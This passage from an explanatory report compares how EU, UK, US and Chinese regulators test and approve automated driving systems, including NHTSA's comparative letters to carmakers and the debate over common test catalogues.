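when the other car enters the lane. Here β is braking of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In the running example, the closing speed is four metres per second, so the limit is 0.58 seconds, or a gap of 2.3 metres. Stack A crashes at gaps below 13 metres and stack B at gaps below nine, so both break the rule. One common limit can thus expose a failure mode that two stacks share, even though their triggers differ.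 But an authority that tested only a ten-metre gap would fail A and pass B.

Manufacturers may depart from these values if they document why the vehicle is still safe. They must also devise further scenarios for the places where their vehicles will drive, so two companies' evidence may not overlap beyond the minimum list. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out tests for automated parking, including one with an object placed behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object its system has to detect, so even the same test can involve objects of different sizes for different cars. The approval authority sets the pass mark and may add scenarios. A company can apply to any member state's authority, so competitors may never have the same assessor. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) on the authorities'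 own tests is part of an effort to make their practice more uniform.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act contains no list of scenarios, but it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Their findings could alert other companies to a danger.

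In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect. The agency also collects crash reports, and NHTSA (2026) said in its request to renew the scheme that it had streamlined the requirements to reduce the burden on companies. Consumer Reports (2026) wants independent experts to check safety cases. It also wants the crash reports to include the miles driven and whether a remote assistant was involved, which would make companies easier to compare. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments. It is also taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may cover topics such as road works and emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The UN vote does not settle American law either, because a country can adopt all or part of a global regulation,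 or give written notice of why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

China's planned standard would go furthest towards common tests. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that drafting was complete by June and that the standard introduces standardised test scenarios. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the standard will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within set conditions.

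### Letters to twelve carmakers

A regulator has at least once asked other companies about a failure first seen in one company's system. In 2021, about a month after NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot over crashes at emergency scenes, it wrote to 12 other carmakers, which Automotive Fleet lists. By then it knew of a dozen such crashes, with 17 injuries and one death, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA asks 12 automakers for electronic driver aid system data*. NHTSA asked each company how its driver-assistance features worked and how it determined whether they were on during an accident. It said it wanted the information for a "comparative analysis", as quoted in BloombergQuint's *Tesla Probe Leads NHTSA to Request Documents From 12 Carmakers*.

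When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it called Tesla an industry outlier because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver's attention with few limits on where drivers could use it. The comparison produced a finding about design, but it did not show whether the other companies' cars would have hit the same parked vehicles, because NHTSA's letters had requested documents and not test runs. NHTSA could write similar letters to every robotaxi operator, asking how many stopped school buses its cars had met and how many they had passed. The answers would give rates per encounter without giving anyone access to the software.

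### The dispute over common catalogues

The argument for a common catalogue is that companies' results are hard to compare without one. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard of a competent and careful driver, and could choose among different approaches. In the running example, the EU formula requires a car to avoid a collision at a gap of three metres, but the reference driver used earlier, who takes 0.6 seconds to react, needs 3.4 metres. One company could therefore count the crash as a failure and another as unavoidable. Carmakers also want clearer tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks for objective measures based on scenarios, and complains that without them manufacturers face an endless number of tests.

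The argument against using a catalogue is that it misses weaknesses peculiar to one stack. Only someone who had tested Apollo 7.0 or read its code would think to list the route change that leaves it stuck at a stop sign. A catalogue can also make stacks look more alike than they are. Suppose two stacks have 12 weaknesses each, only two of them shared, and a catalogue of well-known dangers includes both shared weaknesses and one unshared weakness from each stack. Each stack then fails three tests, two of which the other also fails. After both companies fix these failures, both stacks pass every test, but each still has nine weaknesses that the other lacks.

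Both arguments are sound, but for different uses. A catalogue is a fair way to check that every car handles known dangers, but finding out how far a failure extends takes a cross-model test. An approval authority could combine the two by adding the failures it finds in each system to the next edition of the catalogue, without naming the company. It would need permission to reuse what it had learned, which the carmakers oppose in their comments.

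It may be easier to start with suppliers that serve several carmakers. In October 2026, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented initial ideas in a paper for approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier's system would then not need a full assessment for every model that uses it, and a failure found in it would immediately be relevant to every brand using it. The paper also lists difficulties: the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, either might withhold information from the other, and it is unclear who would be legally responsible.
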